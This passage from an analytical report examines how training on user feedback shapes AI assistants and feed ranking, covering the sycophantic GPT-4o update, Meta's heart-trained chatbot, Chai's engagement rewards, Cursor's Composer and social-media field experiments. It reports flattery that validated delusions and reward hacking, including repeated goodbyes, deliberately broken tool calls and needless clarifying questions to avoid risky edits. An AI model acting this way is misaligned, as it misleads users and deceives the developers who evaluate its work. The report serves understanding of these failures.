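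Højmark and colleagues note that the trend in o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The invented documents could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. o3's grader scored completed work rather than users' reactions. If a company rewarded a chatbot for thumbs up, a similar tendency could lead it to pursue them even where the user would object on reflection, but the researchers didn't test this.

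### What transfers to live products

A live chatbot would develop the targeting that Williams and colleagues found only if some users rewarded harmful replies, the model could recognise those users, it produced such replies during training, and the rest of the reward was too weak to prevent them. The first two conditions are plausible, because people sometimes reward flattery or a false confirmation, and conversations contain many clues about who is writing. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has even more clues.

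Live systems may differ most on the last condition. The main chatbot experiment used approval as its only reward, whereas Meta combined predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness and safety scores still fell in Meta's offline checks, so the direction of the effect may carry over to live systems even if the extreme behaviour does not. The simulated rates of harm are not forecasts, because they depend on how the researchers wrote the users. The researchers also chose the 2% share of gameable users rather than estimating it from real people.

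Results from paid annotators, including the failure to reproduce the RLHF result, don't settle whether training on users' ratings leads to targeting. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal personal details in the same conversations they rate.

The experiments are also too short to reveal much about slow effects. Ten rounds of a trust game or two exchanges with a chatbot can't show whether somebody becomes dependent on a product or changes her beliefs over months.

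Benchmarks would probably also miss bad behaviour in models trained on real users, because the failure doesn't depend on exactly how the simulated users behaved. If a model behaves badly only in response to rare cues, a general test will seldom contain those cues. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs from the training conversations themselves, which only the company training the model can do. Outsiders may have to rely on users noticing the problem, as users did when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

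## What happened when AI assistants were trained on live user feedback?

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see the new version flattered people too much, and it began withdrawing the update on Monday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported, in which ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed somebody's decision to stop taking medication. It told a user who had come off medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

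### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published two explanations within days. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals, each with its own weight, score the model's replies on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them.

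The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which until then had limited the flattery. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measures.

Before release, the new model generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Managers decided to release the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

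The company spent two days watching how people used the update. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The full rollback began on 28 April and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do less about flattery they continue to enjoy.

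By late July, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### What the *New York Times* reported

A later investigation by the *New York Times* puts more emphasis on growth. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. One candidate for the April update, which staff called "HH", won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and warned that it was too sycophantic to release, but management released it anyway.

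Both accounts describe good A/B results, uneasy staff and a decision to go ahead, but they conflict on what the staff said. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, whereas the newspaper reports that staff did warn about sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, a better test might not have helped, because the company already had the information and gave more weight to the metric.

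According to the reporting, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected how OpenAI trained the model, and return visits affected which version it released. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", which could include return visits, but its account doesn't mention return rates or the version called HH.

The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update can't account for all of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been getting emails about disturbing conversations since March, and The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. The cases reporters collected also can't show how often such crises happen, or how many of these people would have had one without a chatbot.

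### How much did the ratings contribute?

Georgetown Law calls the update an example of reward hacking, in which the system learned to please customers in the moment instead of helping them. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift.

The ratings reward was one of several changes in the update, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had all the other changes but not the ratings reward. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

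Even someone with all of OpenAI's records might be unable to say what percentage of the sycophancy the ratings reward caused, because the changes may have interacted. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings reward scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. If the ratings reward has 30% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Then another change cuts the primary reward's margin from 1 point to 0.6. The frank reply would still win without the ratings reward, but with it the flattering reply wins by 0.6 to 0.42. Neither change alone would have made the flattering reply win, so there is no correct way to divide the blame between them.

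Meta's experiment with hearts is much easier to interpret, because Han and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and their replies were about as long as before. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The training also produced a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the version without the hearts reward to 2.0% when that reward had a lower weight and 2.8% when it had a higher one. When somebody typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions asked about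 half as many follow-up questions.

With these changes, helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms. The 28% increase at the higher weight meant about 12.8 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight has a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%, which may be too narrow because it treats every message as independent, although one person may send many.

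Training on approval led the assistant to keep saying goodbye, which tends to end conversations rather than prolong them. Meta presumably did not want this either.

### Why people give agreement good ratings

Rewarding a model for high ratings is likely to encourage flattery only if people rate flattery highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

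In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those who got the approving model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

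The other model was a harsh comparison because it was told to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned, and a model that disagreed tactfully might have narrowed it. The researchers measured what people said they would do, so the 13% isn't an actual return rate.

A gap of 9% could still matter a lot in training. Individual ratings are noisy, but a reward model learns from many of them, so a slight tendency in people's ratings can become a consistent difference in its scores. A method like Meta's trains the assistant towards the best-scoring reply, so it would always select the flattering reply if that reply always scored slightly higher than the frank ones.

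Participants had trouble recognising the flattery, and called the approving model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In another of the experiments, neither telling people that the advice came from an AI instead of a person nor making its tone warmer significantly changed its influence. The result for tone suggests that friendliness and approval are separable. When users complained that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's warmth, OpenAI brought some of it back in October 2025, according to The Decoder. In principle, OpenAI could make a model warmer without also making it tell people that they are right.

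Ratings from a live product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might lead people to false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or decisions that went against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

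The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

The exception was people who regretted acting on Claude's suggestions. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Those conversations got much worse ratings than average, partly by definition, since the classifier looked for signs of regret. The contrast with false beliefs is still informative, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give the conversation a low rating, unlike someone who regrets sending a message.

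This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different reply. Users in distress might be grateful for any attentive answer, including one with the problems the classifiers looked for. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they checked, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate relationship advice more generously than coding help.

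They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude generated 3,600 test conversations in which an assistant might distort somebody's beliefs or take over their judgement, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies. Claude then wrote 32 replies to each. Selecting among these replies by the reward model's scores did not change the rate of harmful replies much. The reward model therefore did not favour harmful replies as strongly as raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent them either.

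### Companion bots that kept people talking

A company can also build a reward from what people do next, without asking them for a rating. Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, tried this in 2023, using a reward model to choose among its chatbot's draft replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* compares reward models that learned to predict different reactions. Each ran for thirty days with its own group of new users, alongside a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

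| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Conversation length and retention are less closely connected in the paper's table than its summary suggests. According to the summary, an increase in conversation length of up to 70% "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. In the table, the reward model that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention. The model that predicted whether users would reject a reply produced twice that gain, though it barely lengthened conversations.

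This is roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences would predict if an impulsive self prolongs the chat and a reflective self decides whether to return. A simpler explanation is that asking for a different reply is a direct complaint, whereas a conversation can end for reasons unrelated to the replies, such as the user having to leave.

Chai didn't ask whether its users were better off, and the paper treats engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot. Long conversations can be a bad sign. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, Moore and colleagues found that people tended to continue conversations in which a chatbot endorsed their delusions or told them they were of grand significance. People with delusions may also talk for longer whatever the chatbot says, so this correlation doesn't show that the endorsement kept them talking.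 Either way, a reward model trained to predict whether the user will keep talking would tend to score such replies highly.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has shortened the feedback loop much further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how in 2026 the company trained Composer, an AI model that edits programmers' code. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

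Cursor's engineers use live data because they can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. The speed of the process also means that almost all the data comes from the version in training, so Cursor largely avoids the problem YouTube had with logs from older systems.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These measures are closer to usefulness than hearts or minutes are, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually found it useful. Some of the drop in complaints may come from faster replies, because at Chai, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

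The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the model stops attempting risky ones. Suppose a model makes 100 edits and users keep 80, including 10 of the 20 riskiest. If the model stops attempting those 20, it makes 80 edits and users keep 70. The share rises from 80% to 87.5%, but users get ten fewer useful edits.

Composer learned to avoid risky work in two ways. The first involved *tool calls*, the fixed-format commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it.

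Suppose, for illustration, that success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1 and a broken call gets 0. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then gives an average reward of −0.4. Breaking the call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

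The other, subtler way was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Composer learned to do this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Programmers often want such questions when a request is ambiguous, so each one could look reasonable. But nothing in the reward made another question worse than an edit, and the rate of editing was falling steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, though it hasn't published the new formula.

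### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to calculating rewards can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and react when it doesn't happen, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a problem.

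The argument is correct that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. But reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want, and it didn't in either of Cursor's own examples. Users presumably disliked broken tool calls, but their reactions couldn't affect training while the system was discarding those examples. In the other case, users' reactions, as the reward counted them, encouraged the model to ask too many questions, until Cursor's monitoring caught the problem.

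Programming is a favourable case for the argument because users easily notice when a program doesn't run. Users of Composer currently give feedback within an hour of an edit. That is long enough to notice a broken button, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect future tasks to take longer, with users responding less often but judging finished work.

Advice is a harder case, since the user may never learn that it was bad. With sycophancy, users may even like the fault. When OpenAI ran an A/B test of the new GPT-4o, the responses of the people who tried it favoured release. Users exposed the problem within days of the full launch, but the backlash that The Decoder describes was public criticism, not low scores in the training data.

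An average can also hide harm to a few people, as it did with the simulated chatbot that gave bad advice to only 2% of its users. And someone who gives up on a product stops providing feedback about it.

Frequent releases let developers fix known faults sooner, but leave less time to find faults that automated tests miss. The doubts about GPT-4o came from people who had spent time talking to it, and a five-hour cycle allows little time for that.

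### What companies said in 2026

When OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in January 2026, the executive Fidji Simo wrote that the company "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and would put users' trust ahead of revenue, as PPC Land reported. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still choose whichever model brings people back most often. Chai's results show that the same training can affect time spent and return visits quite differently, and HH reportedly did better on return visits.

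OpenAI certainly wanted people to come back. According to Platformer, Turley told employees in an October 2025 memo that the company aimed to raise ChatGPT's daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A more accurate assistant might meet that target without being more flattering, but the target still creates pressure to release a version like HH when the A/B results favour one.

Advertising gives OpenAI a further financial interest in how people use ChatGPT. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its first tests of adverts, but the update, in *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (the Filipino version of OpenAI's page on the trial), didn't explain how it measures trust. The company has since begun charging some advertisers per click, which ties its revenue to users' engagement with the adverts, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* points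 out. OpenAI says adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if that is true, people who open ChatGPT more often will see more adverts to click on.

Other companies have been more direct about what they optimise. In *CharacterFlywheel*, also from 2026, Meta's engineers named engagement as the goal for their social chatbots. Cursor publicly states which user reactions it tries to improve. When Georgetown Law examined the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on a release. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gives to return visits.

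## What do field studies show about feeds ranked by engagement?

Outsiders have measured how ranking by engagement affects social media feeds, though they can't measure how OpenAI's interest in return visits affects ChatGPT's answers. Some platforms let users turn the ranking off, and in 2020 Meta let academics turn it off for randomly chosen users. Studies usually compare the ranked feed with a *chronological* feed, which shows the newest posts first, normally from accounts the person follows. Engagement ranking clearly changes what people see. Its effects on what they think are smaller and appear in only some experiments.

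### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

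Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, combining predictions for ten actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The study therefore doesn't test reinforcement learning.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary within the chronological timeline:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
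|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
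| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

This study has both the users' own judgement and the comparison feed needed to test whether a ranking exploits users' weaknesses. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, yet users said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the comparison feed.

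For the feed as a whole, though, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, and the ranked tweets made them happier as well as angrier. The gain of 0.06 SD is tiny for a system built to personalise. On this evidence, the claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want holds only for politics.

Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what people want on reflection. Some people may say they don't want angry political tweets because that is the respectable answer. The participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

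Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the ranked timeline, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked timeline, so people's stated preferences were also biased.

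### Why replies might mislead the ranking

A later study of the same platform, now called X, offers a possible reason for the gap between engagement and stated wishes. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024 and asked about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each person.

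Users' values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1). But their values had a correlation of −0.15 with the values that made X more likely to promote a post. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

People's likes and reposts generally matched their values, but their replies didn't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. The correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the predicted chance of a reply could count up to 27 times as much towards a post's score as the predicted chance of a like. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore be training her feed to show her more of them.

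Epstein and colleagues had little data on this explanation and call for a causal test of it. They recorded 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. Still, the explanation only requires engineers to give a high weight to an action that people take for opposite reasons, so it can hold even if the learner doesn't plan ahead.

### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

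Neither of these studies shows whether a ranked feed changes people over time. Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues tested this during the 2020 American presidential election, in an experiment published in 2023. They recruited consenting adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform got a chronological feed, and the rest kept the usual ranking.

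The chronological feed changed a lot of what people saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the Facebook feed, and posts from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Exposure to uncivil content almost halved. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, though from a low base. In an interview for *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Guess put that base at less than 3% of the feed.

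People also spent less time on both platforms and reacted to fewer posts. They spent some of that time on competitors instead, as TikTok use rose by 36% and YouTube use by 20%. Using one feed less therefore didn't mean spending that much less time on screens, and it doesn't show that people were glad to have the time back.

The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, whether they measured disagreement about issues or *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They also found no difference in political knowledge or turnout.

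Two companion experiments on Facebook also ran for three months. In one, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had specified in advance, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

The other experiment removed reshared posts, which critics often blame for spreading falsehoods. By Iyer's figures, participants with ordinary feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those without reshares spent 64% more, which is about 5% less time than the ordinary-feed group. Removing reshares didn't change polarisation, but it made participants worse at identifying recent news events. Guess explained that reshares carry most of the political news on Facebook, and that more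 of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In this case, a feature that raised engagement also informed people.

In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the project's academic side, gave several possible reasons for the lack of effects on attitudes: three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people get information elsewhere. Meta could not censor the findings. But Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, although he thought the studies were rigorous.

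### A control group that changed

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. For part of the experiment, the control group in the 2023 paper therefore saw an emergency version of the feed instead of its usual ranking, and the paper didn't report the changes.

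Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected that result. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59. If the changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%.

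This calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", and the emergency changes didn't cover the whole experiment. The true effect of the changes could also be larger than 24%, because election falsehoods were probably surging at the same time. Even so, judging from these numbers, the dispute seems to affect the size of the difference more than its direction.

The result on attitudes has a similar problem, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had deliberately made safer. It can't show how people would have responded to the ordinary ranking. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the changes, so nobody outside the company can correct for them properly.

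### Switching X's ranking on

The 2020 experiments could only remove the ranking from people who had long used it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested introducing it to people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, called "For you", and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers, working without X's cooperation, randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks.

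| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

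Of people who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The group that started on the ranked feed was about three times as large, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of a detectable effect.

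The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in each kind of feed from several hundred participants. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

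Gauthier and colleagues think that following explains the lopsided result. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and those follows remain when the ranking is turned off. To check this, the team compared what participants would have seen on a chronological feed after the experiment. People who had been given the ranked feed would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Anyone who had used the ranked feed for years would have built up such follows before the experiment, and most of those follows would have remained after the ranking was turned off.

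The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence on opinions. The proportion following at least one conservative account was 3.7 points higher among those who switched to the ranked feed, a difference of about ten people in groups of 270 and 286. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, such as wanting more control, and may have reacted differently for that reason. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry.

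### Why the X and Meta results differ

The two sets of results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranking off, as the Meta experiment had done, they also found no effect on political attitudes. Neither study found an effect on affective polarisation. The new result came from a treatment the Meta experiment didn't include and from questions about current events, on which opinions may be easier to change than party loyalty. A separate experiment did change affective polarisation by moving hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds.

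The shorter experiment found the larger effect, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. How long people had used the ranked feed beforehand may matter. Three months without ranking is a small change in total exposure for someone who has used ranked Facebook for ten years, while seven weeks of ranking is a larger change for someone who had been avoiding it.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, whereas Guess estimated that political news made up about 6% of people's Facebook feeds. The X figure includes every kind of political post, not just news, but the gap is wide enough that a change of ranking on X probably affects a person's political reading much more than one on Facebook. X's ranking also favoured one side. On a platform that amplified both sides equally, people might move in opposite directions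 and leave the average unchanged.

Finally, the studies ran at different times. Meta's experiment took place during a presidential campaign, when people were hearing about politics everywhere and the company had its emergency measures in place. Nobody has run an experiment that gives a ranked feed to Facebook users who have never had one. Until somebody does, the Meta results can't establish that Facebook's ranking had no political effect before 2020.

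### Did X change what its users want?

The X experiment comes closer than the others to showing a preference shift in a live product. Random assignment supports the causal claim for the average user, but the experiment doesn't show which individuals changed, because the researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to conservative posts.

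Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed raised engagement and moved opinions, but this doesn't show user tampering, because they didn't test whether the people whose opinions moved became more engaged than the rest. The conservative tilt could have come from the ranking system learning what gets replies, from decisions by X's owner or staff, or from which accounts were producing popular posts. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

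X's ranked feed also reorders posts from accounts a person follows and adds posts from accounts she doesn't follow. The experiment measured the combined effect, so it can't show how much the learned ranking contributed or whether a longer horizon would have made any difference. The Meta experiments have the same limitation. If these feeds did use reinforcement learning somewhere, comparing them with a chronological feed would not show what it added.

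### YouTube and the missing comparison

YouTube has no simple chronological alternative to its recommendations, so researchers have mostly studied it with automated accounts, often called sock puppets. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts. Each watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from "very left" to "very right". The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and had it follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions through 20 videos.

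The recommendations tended to match the accounts' politics. For very-left accounts, 58% of the top homepage suggestions were also very left, though 16% were right or very right. For very-right accounts, 65.5% were very right.

There was little sign that the suggestions became steadily more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the matching videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones as they followed the suggestions. However, a growing share of suggestions came from channels that other researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. The share never exceeded 2.5%, yet more than 32% of the accounts received at least one such suggestion, as did up to 40% of very-right accounts. Even if each video had only an independent 2% chance of coming from such a channel, 33% of viewers would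 see at least one within 20 videos.

Another audit from the same year, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), used six political personas and found a tilt to the left. Haroon and colleagues had found the strongest pull towards matching and problematic videos on the right. Such results depend on how researchers build their accounts and score videos, which is a reason not to conclude much from the direction of either result.

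A bigger problem is that an audit doesn't show what a real person would have watched if she had ignored the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, heavily over-representing far-right viewers.

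For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. Each of the other three followed recommendations by a different fixed rule, taking the top "up next" video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The difference between the first account and the others estimates how far the person's own choices departed from what YouTube would have recommended.

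On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history.

This is compatible with the finding that recommendations match a viewer's politics. Suppose a woman with a far-right viewing history would choose 60 far-right videos out of her next 100 on her own, but would watch only 40 if she followed the recommendations. Auditors would correctly find that YouTube recommends far more far-right videos to her than to a centrist, even though following those recommendations would reduce the number she watches.

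Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapt. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history. If the system worked to keep people watching far-right videos, these suggestions would presumably fade more slowly.

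But the method treats the videos a person really watched as her own preference, whatever led her to them. YouTube was recommending videos to her throughout that period, and perhaps for years before. If recommendations had given her a taste for far-right videos in 2018, her later viewing would look like free choice. Automated accounts can't acquire tastes, so experiments with them can measure recommendations but not preference shifts.

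*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports naturalistic experiments on people using YouTube recommendations, and the results support the conclusion in its title. Like the Meta experiments, they don't rule out effects that develop slowly.

The results also apply to a particular version of YouTube. The company changed its recommendations substantially in 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who used viewing histories from late 2021 and 2022, limit their conclusion to the period after the changes. Outsiders also can't tell which part of the system produced a suggestion, because the reinforcement learning policy that Chen and colleagues described was only one part of YouTube's recommender and an automated account receives only the final list.

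### How publishers and parties adapted to Facebook's reward

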